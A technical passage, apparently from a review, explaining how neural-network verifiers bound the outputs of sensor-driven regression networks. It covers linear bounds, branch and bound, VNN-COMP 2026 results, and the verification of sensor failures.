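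Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped functions. Both always increase, so interval bounds need only their values at l and u. For linear bounds, Singh and colleagues use the fact that the curve bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. The straight line between the curve's end points is therefore a lower bound when the whole range is positive and an upper bound when it is negative. For every other bound, they draw a line through one end of the curve, using the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The curve is at least this steep throughout the range, so the line stays below it when drawn through the left end and above it when drawn through the right end. DeepZ's two parallel lines both have this slope.

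For tanh over [−0.4, 0.4], the slope at either end is about 0.856 and the two bounding lines are about 0.075 apart, compared with 0.2 for an undecided ReLU over the same range. Over [−0.2, 0.2], the distance falls to about 0.01 for tanh and 0.1 for ReLU. A tanh neuron adds some error unless its input is fixed, but the error shrinks quickly as the range narrows. A ReLU adds error only when it is undecided, but that error is large.

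A recurrent network reads the window one time step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. For a window of fixed length, an analyst can unroll these steps into an ordinary network whose layers share their weights. The same analysis then applies, as Ko and colleagues showed in 2019, because any composition of sound rules is also sound. A window of 30 steps becomes a network at least 30 layers deep, and the bounds loosen with that depth.

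Many recurrent networks also multiply two varying quantities, such as a stored value and a gate that determines how much of it to keep. Such a product is not a weighted sum, so it needs its own rule. Suppose p is at least lₚ and q is at least l_q. Then (p − lₚ)(q − l_q) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound:

pq ≥ l_q·p + lₚ·q − lₚ·l_q.

If p has an upper limit uₚ, the product (uₚ − p)(q − l_q) cannot be negative either, which gives the upper bound pq ≤ l_q·p + uₚ·q − uₚ·l_q. Both bounds are linear in p and q, so substitution can continue through them to the input.

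### Faster analysers and automatically written rules

A linear-bound analyser has to determine which neurons can influence which others, which coefficients must be zero and which ones repeat. This is much of the analysis, and it depends only on the network's architecture, not its weights, but general tools repeat it in every run. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) do it once per architecture and generate a specialised program that accepts any weights and any input box. They prove that, in exact arithmetic, the programs generated by their system, Scepter, compute the same bounds as the general analysis.

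Scepter completed a DeepPoly analysis of the image network VGG-16, with 13.6 million neurons, and of ResNet50, with 2.94 million. The largest network any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000 neurons. On graphics processors, Scepter was on average 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for linear bounds, over the networks both could handle. The bounds are as loose as before, so completing an analysis does not guarantee a useful proof about the network.

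RUL networks are far smaller than VGG-16, so their size is rarely an obstacle. They may benefit more from reusing the generated program. For example, the study by Ducoffe and colleagues checks the same network at 1,000 test points, and one program could handle the boxes around all of them, as well as any retrained version of the network. A faster tool can also prove more properties when it splits a box into many smaller ones. With the same splitting procedure and 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved 68 properties for which auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

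Another obstacle is that someone has to devise a sound rule for every new activation function. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) use a large language model to propose rules. A separate checker then uses an automated logic solver to either prove a rule sound for every possible input shape or find a case where it fails. A score measures how far each failed rule is from being sound, and the closest one goes back to the model with its counterexample for another attempt.

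Their main illustration is HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. Gu and colleagues report that no published DeepPoly rule for it was sound for all inputs, and that their system found one using the openly available model Llama 4 Maverick. A bad suggestion from the model wastes time but cannot cause a false proof, as long as the checker is correct. A sound rule is not necessarily useful, since one that always returned the interval [0, 1] for HardSigmoid would also pass the check. Gu and colleagues therefore also compared precision, and report that the generated rules match the precision of handwritten ones for common nonlinear functions.

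## What can be done when the bounds are too loose to decide?

An "unknown" verdict means the network may or may not be stable. For the two-sensor network, the linear bounds of [1.4, 2.4] give this verdict both at δ = 0.5, where the network is stable, and at δ = 0.3, where it is not. A tool can settle the question by finding a counterexample or by tightening the bounds until they fit inside the permitted range. Most tools try both because there is no way to tell in advance which will work.

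### Searching for a counterexample

Falsification means searching for a counterexample, most simply by running the network on random points from the box. For δ = 0.3, which allows outputs from 1.7 to 2.3, the reading (0.8, 0.8) produces 1.6, so the property is false. About 16% of the points in this box violate the tolerance, so a sample of twenty random points includes a violation about 97% of the time.

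Random search gets much worse as the number of readings grows. Suppose the output is the sum of 216 readings, each with an error of up to e. If every error is at its maximum and in the same direction, the output changes by 216e. At a random point, most of the errors cancel, and the output typically changes by only about 8.5e. Even half the maximum change is almost 13 standard deviations from the mean, so random sampling would practically never find it.

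The gradient shows how fast the output changes with each reading, and computing it takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at some point in the box and repeatedly moves the readings a small step in the direction that lowers the output. If a reading leaves its interval, PGD moves it back to the nearest end. For the sum of 216 readings, PGD moves directly toward the worst corner. In the two-sensor network, it might start at (1.1, 1.0), where y = 2x₂ = 2 and the first sensor has no effect. Two steps of 0.1 lower x₂ to 0.9 and then 0.8, and y falls to 1.8 and then 1.6, which refutes δ = 0.3. To search for outputs that are too high, PGD steps in the opposite direction.

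A tool can also use the bounds to choose an input to test for a violation. The lower line for y, 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2, is smallest at (0.8, 0.8), so the tool can run the network there. The output, 1.6, is a real violation for δ = 0.3 but not for δ = 0.5, although the line falls to 1.4 at that point. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the general scheme, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which the verifier checks whether a suggested counterexample is real and, if it is not, refines its model of the system and tries again.

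PGD can get stuck in a local minimum or on a flat region where the gradient is zero, so tools restart it from many points. One VNN-COMP benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45 of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that relies on PGD for falsification, found none.

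### Optimising the slopes

DeepPoly chooses its lower lines by area, regardless of the property being verified. α-CROWN instead searches over lines αz, with slopes α between 0 and 1, for those that give the tightest final bound.

For the output ReLU(z₂) − 0.5z₂, which equals |z₂|/2, DeepPoly's slope of 0 gave a lower limit of −0.2. With a slope of α, the lower bound is (α − 0.5)z₂, which is never below −0.4·|α − 0.5|. At α = 0.5 the limit rises to 0, the exact minimum. A large network has a slope for every undecided neuron and no simple formula for the best combination, so α-CROWN improves the slopes step by step with gradient ascent. It can stop at any time without risking a false proof, because every combination it tries is sound.

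Slope optimisation does not help with y itself, because the lower limit of 1.4 comes from the undecided neuron's upper line, which has no adjustable slope.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

If the intervals of the hidden neurons stay fixed, even the best slopes cannot give a tighter bound than linear programming obtains from the full triangle around each ReLU, which is 1.4 in the example. Tightening those intervals makes the triangles smaller, but it cannot remove the kink of a neuron that really is active for some inputs and inactive for others. Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier in 2019. In their experiments, solving the linear programs exactly still left a large gap between what analysers could prove and what attacks could refute.

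A tool can get past the barrier by enclosing several operations together. The triangle bounds a₂ in terms of z₂ alone and ignores the two readings behind it. Since x₂ is at least 0.8, x₁ − x₂ is at most x₁ − 0.8, which is never negative. Therefore a₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.8, and

y = x₁ + x₂ − a₂ ≥ x₂ + 0.8 ≥ 1.6.

This is the exact minimum, and it proves stability for δ = 0.4. However, Singh and colleagues note that treating a layer's weighted sums and ReLUs jointly typically takes an exponential number of inequalities. Some analysers instead bound small, overlapping groups of neurons jointly. α,β-CROWN adds selected inequalities, called cutting planes, to tighten its bounds.

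### Splitting the input box

A tool can also cut the box into smaller boxes and analyse each separately. If the property holds in every piece, it holds in the whole box, and a counterexample in any piece refutes it. Smaller boxes give every neuron a narrower range, so fewer neurons are undecided and the remaining gaps shrink.

For δ = 0.5, the lower limit on y has to reach 1.5. Linear bounds on the pieces give:

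| Piece | Lower limit on y | Result for δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.73 | proved |
| x₂ from 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.47 | split again at x₁ = 1.0 |
| – with x₁ from 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.6 | proved |
| – with x₁ from 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.5 | proved, with no margin |

If the last square has width w instead of 0.2, its lower limit is 1.6 − w/2. With more splitting, this limit gets arbitrarily close to 1.6 but never reaches it. Linear bounds with input splitting alone therefore cannot prove that the network is stable for δ = 0.4, even though it is.

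Sometimes a tool can discard part of the box without splitting it. Since y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2, y is at least 1.5 wherever 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≥ 1.7. Any counterexample for δ = 0.5 must lie in the rest of the box, where x₁ is below 1.0 and x₂ is below about 0.87. Linear bounds on that smaller box give a lower limit of 1.55, which completes the proof. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN gained such a feature that year. Its developers say the feature can more than halve the time needed to verify Lyapunov functions.

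Input splitting works best when few readings vary. Halving the range of every varying reading once produces four boxes if two readings vary, but about a billion if one sensor channel varies over 30 time steps. Tools can instead split only the readings that seem to matter most, but when hundreds of readings contribute to the output, halving the range of one barely tightens the bounds.

The ACAS Xu networks in the competition advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and have only five inputs. Agate, which uses nothing more precise than interval analysis but splits the input box, proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple, which optimises its linear bounds but never splits, proved 54. On a benchmark of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, Agate proved no properties, while SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 that α,β-CROWN proved.

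### Splitting an undecided neuron

Neuron splitting divides the problem into cases according to the sign of a ReLU's input. In the two-sensor network, only the right-hand neuron is undecided. Splitting it gives the two formulas from the hand calculation, y = x₁ + x₂ for z₂ ≤ 0 and y = 2x₂ for z₂ ≥ 0, which together give the true range [1.6, 2.4]. A single split therefore proves stability for both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.4.

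Both cases happen to give exact limits even over the whole box. In general, the analysis also has to use the condition that defines the case. For the output |z₂|/2, the case z₂ ≥ 0 leaves 0.5z₂, but the box still contains readings with z₂ = −0.4, so a bound over the whole box is only −0.2. For any β ≥ 0, the product βz₂ is not negative in this case, so

0.5z₂ ≥ 0.5z₂ − βz₂ = (0.5 − β)z₂.

At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0 everywhere in the box, which gives the exact limit. β-CROWN attaches such a multiplier to each split and optimises it along with the slopes, so it needs no separate linear programming solver for each case.

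Branch and bound repeats splitting and bounding until it reaches an answer. The tool keeps a list of unresolved cases and bounds the output in each one. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there and stops if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it picks another undecided neuron and replaces the case with two new ones. Tools rank neurons by an estimate of how much a split would improve the bounds, because a good choice can resolve many cases at once. For ReLU networks, this procedure is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer if given enough time. After enough splits, every neuron has a fixed sign, so the output is a linear function of the readings and a linear program can find its exact limits. Splitting also tightens bounds for smooth activations such as tanh, but without a guarantee of reaching an answer.

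The number of cases in neuron splitting depends on how many neurons are undecided, so it suits noise that affects every reading in the window. If only one or two readings vary, splitting their intervals is usually simpler and works for any activation function. PyRAT, an abstract interpretation tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at once.

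### Exact star sets and mixed-integer programs

When a ReLU is undecided, exact star-set analysis splits the star in two instead of enclosing the ReLU in a triangle. One part has the added constraint z ≤ 0, so the neuron outputs zero, and the other has z ≥ 0, so it outputs z. In the two-sensor network, this produces one star for x₁ ≤ x₂ and one for x₁ ≥ x₂, and the union of their output ranges is exactly [1.6, 2.4].

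The stars also preserve how the outputs depend on the readings, so NNV, the star-set tool that Pal and colleagues used, can compute all counterexamples instead of just one. For δ = 0.3, these include every point with x₂ below 0.85, whatever the first sensor reads.

A mixed-integer program leaves the case distinctions to a general optimisation solver. For an undecided neuron with input z in [l, u] and output a, it adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

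a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ub, a ≤ z − l(1 − b).

The constraints for each undecided ReLU neuron relate its input z to its output a through a binary variable b. If b = 0, they force a = 0 and z ≤ 0. If b = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0. Minimising and maximising the network's output under these constraints gives its exact range. A neuron needs no binary variable if earlier analysis has already fixed the sign of z, so tight bounds from that analysis make the program smaller.

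The solver typically starts by allowing b to be a fraction, and the constraints then describe exactly the triangle. In the example, the readings (0.8, 0.8) with b = 0.5 allow a₂ = 0.2 and y = 1.4, the same loose limit as before. The solver then tries b = 0 and b = 1 separately and gets a limit of 1.6 both times. This is branch and bound on the neurons, using linear programs to compute the bounds.

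### Why the cost can grow exponentially

With p undecided neurons, there may be 2ᵖ cases to check. For 50 neurons, that could be about 10¹⁵ cases, which would take about 36 years at a million cases per second. Branch and bound usually avoids most of this work because one good bound can settle many cases at once, but no known method avoids it for every network.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". A network can represent this question. If each input is 0 for false or 1 for true, then

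1 − ReLU(C − A − B)

is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, but A − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only at the two ends, so a second output can detect values in between. A verifier that quickly answered every question about such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does so for every list of clauses.

This result concerns the worst case, and particular problems may be easy. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. But Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained with a method meant to make proofs easier. For one network, it ran out of time on 14% of the properties.

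How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights represent the function. If a neuron's input z is never negative, its ReLU outputs z unchanged. For any constant c, z also equals c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z). If c is inside the range of z, using this formula replaces one decided neuron with two undecided ones without changing the network's output. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks that its designers rewrote to make more neurons undecided. SuperSimple proved 28 of the benchmark's 96 true properties without splitting, while the two best tools proved all 96.

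### The order of the steps

A practical pipeline runs the cheap methods first:

1. Compute f(x), then look for a counterexample with random samples and gradient steps.
2. Bound the output with intervals, and then with zonotopes or linear bounds if necessary.
3. Optimise the slopes.
4. Start branch and bound, splitting the box if few readings vary and the neurons otherwise. Continue to look for counterexamples in the pieces.
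5. If the network is small, pass the remaining cases to a mixed-integer solver or an exact star-set analysis.

Falsification comes first because a proof attempt on a false property may use up all the available time, whereas one counterexample ends the work. Even when the early bounds don't settle the property, they show which neurons are undecided, so the later steps need to split fewer of them. NNV similarly starts with a fixed number of simulations, then uses increasingly precise star sets, and ends with the exact analysis.

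SuperSimple shows how far the first three steps go. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in VNN-COMP's regular track, or 46%, while α,β-CROWN solved 94%. Most of the difference was in proofs. SuperSimple refuted 1,007 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 to its 1,982. For an engineer checking a thousand test windows, the early steps may find most of the violations, but proving many of the true properties will require splitting.

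### How far current tools reach

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The best tool on each of the 24 regular benchmarks receives 100 points, so the maximum score is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Main methods | Score | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound, cutting planes | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | zonotopes, linear bounds, star sets, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
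| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, input or neuron splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | logic solver combined with abstract bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, input and neuron splitting | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | star sets, zonotopes | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
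| 9 | SuperSimple | PGD, linear bounds | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | abstract bounds, branch and bound | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | sampling and black-box optimisation | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | intervals, input splitting | 0 | 254 | 0 |

A tool can score low just because it entered few benchmarks. Agate scored zero because a software bug made its counterexamples invalid. The 204 properties listed as "proved" for SobolBox are not proven, because it derives its bounds from sampled outputs. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. NNV also has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

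α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Vibecheck is new, and its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It had no incorrect results in the competition, although that does not prove its code sound.

Several benchmarks concern networks that output a quantity. The last column gives the number of problems the best tool solved, whether by proof or refutation.

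| Regression benchmark | Output | Parameters | Varying inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | control signal for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| TLL Verify Bench | one number (synthetic networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys | estimates for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| ml4acopf | constraint violations in a predicted power-grid state | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
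| cGAN | distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

Several tools also solved the whole Collins RUL benchmark. These results are encouraging for sensor networks, but the largest networks in the table have few varying inputs. The power-grid benchmark is closer to the case of noise on a whole sensor window. The tools differed more on it, with α,β-CROWN solving 68 problems, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19.

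Image classifiers leave more problems unsolved:

| Image classification benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
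| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network, but some of these properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they multiply varying quantities together and their properties allow every pixel to change. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, the tools found 36 counterexamples but no proofs.

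The transformer figure leaves out ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 properties. No other tool proved more than 123, and the competition report does not explain the difference. The benchmark's designers removed most properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. They also removed properties that basic linear bounds could easily prove, as did the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, so a tool would succeed more often on ordinary test images than these solve rates suggest.

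## How can sensor failures be verified?

A box around the recorded window describes noise well but sensor failures poorly. If the wire of a temperature probe breaks, the reading may jump from 600 degrees to 0 without taking any value in between. The input set is then a union of the usual noise box, which covers the case where every sensor works, and a separate piece for each possible failure.

Suppose that either sensor of the two-sensor network may read 0, but not both at once, while a working sensor still reads between 0.8 and 1.2. For readings that are not negative, the network's formula simplifies to y = x₂ + min(x₁, x₂), which makes the outputs easy to find:

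- If both sensors work, y lies in [1.6, 2.4].
- If sensor 1 reads 0, then y = x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2].
- If sensor 2 reads 0, then y = 0.

Under noise, a tolerance of 0.4 was enough. With one dead sensor the tolerance has to be 2, which is the whole nominal output.

Modeling the failure as noise of ±100% would change the property being verified. Both readings would then range over [0, 2] and y could reach 4, although no failure on the list raises y above 2.4.

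Experiments also suggest that robustness to noise and robustness to sensor failures are different problems. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) trained networks to detect seismic events and machine faults from eight channels. Simple convolutional detectors performed well when channels went to zero, but when the noise had almost twice the power of the signal, their detection score fell to between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more elaborate network with the same training scored 0.94 in that noise but had no advantage when channels were lost. These are average scores for classifiers, so they don't bound the worst case for a regression network, but they are a reason not to treat a noise certificate as evidence about failures.

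### What a failed sensor sends to the network

| Failure | Readings of the failed sensor | Input set for those readings |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | one fixed value |
| Saturated | the upper or lower end of the measuring range | two fixed values |
| Stuck | the last good reading, repeated | one unknown number, the same at every later step |
| Spike | anything in the measuring range, for one or a few steps | a wide interval at those steps |
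| Missing | no number arrives | whatever the software fills in |

In each case the other sensors keep their noise intervals.

These physical values still have to be scaled. For the temperature channel, with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 0 becomes −120 at the network's input, far outside anything in the training data. Setting the scaled input to 0 simulates a sensor that reports 600 degrees, which is a reasonable model of software that replaces lost readings with the mean, but not of a dead probe.

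A stuck sensor takes more care to model than a dead one. If it freezes at time step s, all later readings repeat reading s, whose exact value is unknown because it contains noise. A zonotope can capture this repetition by using one noise symbol for all of these readings, whereas a box would let each one vary separately. In a window of 20 steps, the sensor may freeze after any of the first 19, or it may have frozen before the window began, in which case all 20 readings equal some older value.

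It also matters whether the system detects the failure. A missing reading is easy to detect, and a dead or saturated sensor usually gives an implausible value, but a sensor stuck at an ordinary value may pass every check. If the system detects the failure, the network receives a substitute value; otherwise, it receives the faulty one. A specification therefore needs separate input sets for the two cases.

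### Counting the patterns

Failures that last for the whole window are few. With the 17 channels of the turbofan data, there are 17 ways for one sensor to die and 136 ways for two. Intermittent failures are far more numerous, because every combination of lost readings is a pattern of its own. If one particular sensor may lose up to 3 of its 20 readings, there are

20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 patterns.

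If up to three readings can be lost from any one of eight sensors, there are 10,800 possible combinations of lost readings. If the lost readings can come from different sensors, they can fall anywhere among 160 readings, and there are 682,800 combinations.

Knowledge of the hardware can reduce these numbers. If a loose connection always interrupts consecutive readings, one sensor has only 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 patterns, and eight sensors have 456. Fewer checks are also needed if a failed reading may take any value in a range that includes the healthy ones. The piece in which three readings fail then contains the pieces in which only one or two of them fail, so 1,140 checks per sensor are enough. This shortcut does not work if a failed reading is exactly 0, because 0 does not cover the healthy values.

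The engineer also has to decide how many simultaneous failures to allow, which reliability data can inform. *On the use of Probabilistic Model-Checking for the Verification of Prognostics Applications* (Aizpurua and Catterson, 2015) argues that verifying a remaining-life prediction has to include failures of the hardware that gathers the data. Its example is a power transformer with duplicated temperature and current sensors. It assumes hypothetical rates of 0.01 failures and 0.25 repairs per month for each sensor, which puts a sensor out of action about 3.8% of the time. With eight such sensors failing independently, two or more would be down about 3.5% of the time, and three or more about 0.3%. A proof for at most one failure would not cover the 3.5% of the time when two or more are down. Sensors that share a power supply are not independent, and the specification should treat the loss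 of that supply as a single failure affecting all of them.

Aizpurua and Catterson use probabilistic model checking to compute how likely the data supply is to fail. They assume that a failure stops the predictions, so their method provides no bounds for a network that keeps running on bad data.

### Enumerating the patterns

The most direct method is to analyse each piece separately, as with the parts of a split box. Any violation can then be traced to the failure pattern that caused it.

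For the two-sensor network, this requires three analyses. With sensor 2 at 0, both ReLUs take x₁ as input and output it unchanged, so the two terms cancel under linear bounds and the result is exactly 0. Intervals would give a lower bound of only −0.4. With sensor 1 at 0, linear bounds give [0.8, 1.2], and the noise box gives [1.4, 2.4] as before. The lowest of the three lower bounds is 0, which is the true minimum.

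A dead sensor contributes no uncertainty, so each failure pattern leaves fewer neurons undecided than the noise box does and is easier to analyse. The full analysis can still be slow because there are many patterns. At a hundredth of a second each, 10,800 patterns take under two minutes for one test window but 30 hours for a thousand windows.

### Enclosing everything in one box

A tool that accepts only boxes can take the smallest box that contains every piece. For the example this is [0, 1.2] for both readings. Now x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, and intervals give y ≥ 0 − 1.2 = −1.2. Linear bounds use the line 0.5z₂ + 0.6 above the undecided ReLU, which leads to

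y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.6 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6.

The minimum over the box is −0.6, at (0, 0). The requirement excludes this point because both sensors have failed there. Analyzing the box once takes little compute, and a proof for the box is valid for every piece, but the box also includes inputs where more than one sensor has failed.

The box loses a lot of precision when the window is long. For example, if any 3 of 160 readings may drop to zero, the box also includes the case in which all 160 do.

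### Keeping the limit on the number of failures

The tool can restore the limit at the last step, when it computes the smallest value of the linear bound. In the example, the bound 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6 is valid everywhere in the enclosing box, so it is also valid for the readings that can occur. With both sensors working, its smallest value is 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.0. Losing sensor 1 lowers this by up to 0.4, and losing sensor 2 lowers it by up to 1.2. Only one sensor may fail, so the tool subtracts the larger number and gets −0.2.

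The same rule works for any number of sensors. Write the linear lower bound as a constant b plus one weighted sum of readings for each sensor. For sensor i, let hᵢ be the smallest value of its sum when the sensor works and fᵢ the smallest value when it has failed. The most harm its failure can do is

dᵢ = max(0, hᵢ − fᵢ).

If at most k sensors fail, then

f(x′) ≥ b + (h₁ + h₂ + …) − (the sum of the k largest dᵢ).

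The linear function lies below the network's output throughout the enclosing box, and the box contains every allowed window, so the function's minimum over the allowed windows is a lower limit on the output. This minimum is easy to find exactly because a linear function adds up the contributions of the sensors. Failing sensor i changes only its own term, so the worst choice is always the k sensors with the largest dᵢ, and the tool doesn't need to search through combinations. For an upper limit, the tool starts from the linear upper bound and adds the k largest increases.

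The value of fᵢ may come from a list of failure types. For a stuck sensor, for example, the tool evaluates the sum for every possible freeze step and takes the smallest result. For intermittent failures, the tool covers all 10,800 patterns above by computing the harm from each of the 160 readings, adding the three largest values within each sensor, and subtracting the largest of the eight totals.

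The line must be valid on the enclosing box. The noise box gave a tighter line, 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2, but it is not valid for failed readings. At (0.8, 0), it equals 0.2 while the network outputs 0, so a tool that reused this line would report a false bound.

| Treatment of "at most one sensor reads 0" | Lower bound on y | Largest fall from the nominal output of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on the enclosing box | −1.2 | 3.2 |
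| Linear bounds on the enclosing box | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| Linear bounds with the one-failure limit | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Enumeration with linear bounds | 0 | 2.0 |

The gap between −0.2 and 0 arises because the undecided neuron's line has to cover inputs from −1.2 to 1.2, although the neuron's input covers a much shorter range in each separate piece.

### What few-pixel attacks have taught

The k-failure rule comes from research on image classifiers. A few-pixel attack changes a few pixels, by any amount, to make a classifier choose the wrong class. The set of images that differ from the original in at most t pixels is called an ℓ0-ball, after the ℓ0 "norm", which counts how many entries change, regardless of how much they change. Chiang et al. and Xu et al. proposed bounds of this type in 2020. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen,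 2025) extends the rule to arbitrary input ranges and to pixels with several colour channels, which an attacker may change together. A sensor with many time steps has the same structure as a pixel with many channels.

They also worked out the smallest convex set containing all the allowed readings. Suppose a working sensor reads exactly 1, a failed one reads anything from 0 to 1, and at most one of two sensors fails. The allowed readings form two edges of a square, meeting at (1, 1), and the convex set is the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which leaves out the corner (0, 0). In general, if each input's change is expressed as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, the set contains the readings whose fractions add up to at most t. A linear function has the same minimum over this set as over the original pieces, so the k-failure rule gives the best result that a given linear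 bound allows.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's formula gives the convex set about a billionth of the box's volume when 3 of 20 readings may change. But volume is a poor guide to precision. They also tried a simpler shape that drops the limits on individual readings and has almost the same volume as the convex set. It gave worse results than the full box once more than four pixels could change.

On its own, the rule often fails for images. With only one changed pixel, it proved 94 of the 97 robust cases for a fully connected digit classifier, but none of the 94 for the largest convolutional digit classifier and none for the classifiers of clothing and colour photographs. Any pixel may take any value, so the intervals of the hidden neurons become very wide.

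Complete verifiers for this problem, such as Calzone and CoVerD, therefore divide the pixels into overlapping groups. A proof for one group also covers every smaller pattern inside it. The same idea works for a sensor that may lose up to 3 of its 20 readings. A verifier can split the readings into four sets of five. Three lost readings fall in at most three of these sets, so at least one set is always intact. Four analyses therefore cover all 1,350 failure patterns, each keeping one set intact and letting the other 15 readings vary between 0 and their healthy values. Such a collection of 15-reading groups is called a covering design. If one of the four analyses fails, the verifier can split its group into smaller ones. Adding the k-failure rule to CoVerD made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

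*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the problem by where the changes are. Each case specifies a set of pixels and limits how many changes may fall outside it. In the two-sensor example, linear bounds give −0.1 for the case where only sensor 2 may fail and 0.7 for the case where only sensor 1 may fail, so the overall lower bound rises from −0.2 to −0.1. Splitting further on whether sensor 2 has actually failed gives the exact value of 0.

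Deng and colleagues tested their verifier, FocusBranch, on digit and clothing classifiers with up to five changed pixels. They left out images with a known counterexample and allowed 30 minutes per image. FocusBranch proved 641 of the remaining 740 cases, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the k-failure rule and 100 for the original CoVerD. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved 367 of 646. These runs used four high-end graphics processors.

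Sensor failures should be easier to verify than pixel changes in one respect, because there are fewer combinations to check. Five pixels of a small digit image can be chosen in about 2.4 × 10¹² ways, while the turbofan window has only 17 channels, so failures of one or two whole channels can be enumerated easily. Intermittent losses spread over many channels are closer to the image problem. Sensor readings that have not failed are also still noisy, whereas the unchanged pixels in these experiments keep their exact values.

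### Range checks, substitutes and voting

Software usually rejects implausible values, fills gaps and combines redundant sensor readings before they reach the network. If h is this processing, f is the network and x is the raw readings, the deployed system computes f(h(x)), and a proof about f alone may not apply to it.

Suppose a range check accepts readings from 0.5 to 1.5 and replaces any other value with the last accepted one. If a sensor in the two-sensor network dies and the measured quantity has not changed, the substitute lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the existing noise proof covers it. But a sensor stuck at 0.5 passes the check. If this happens to sensor 2, y = 2 × 0.5 = 1. With one undetected failure anywhere in the accepted range, y lies in [1.0, 2.7], so the check halves the largest change in y, from 2 to 1.

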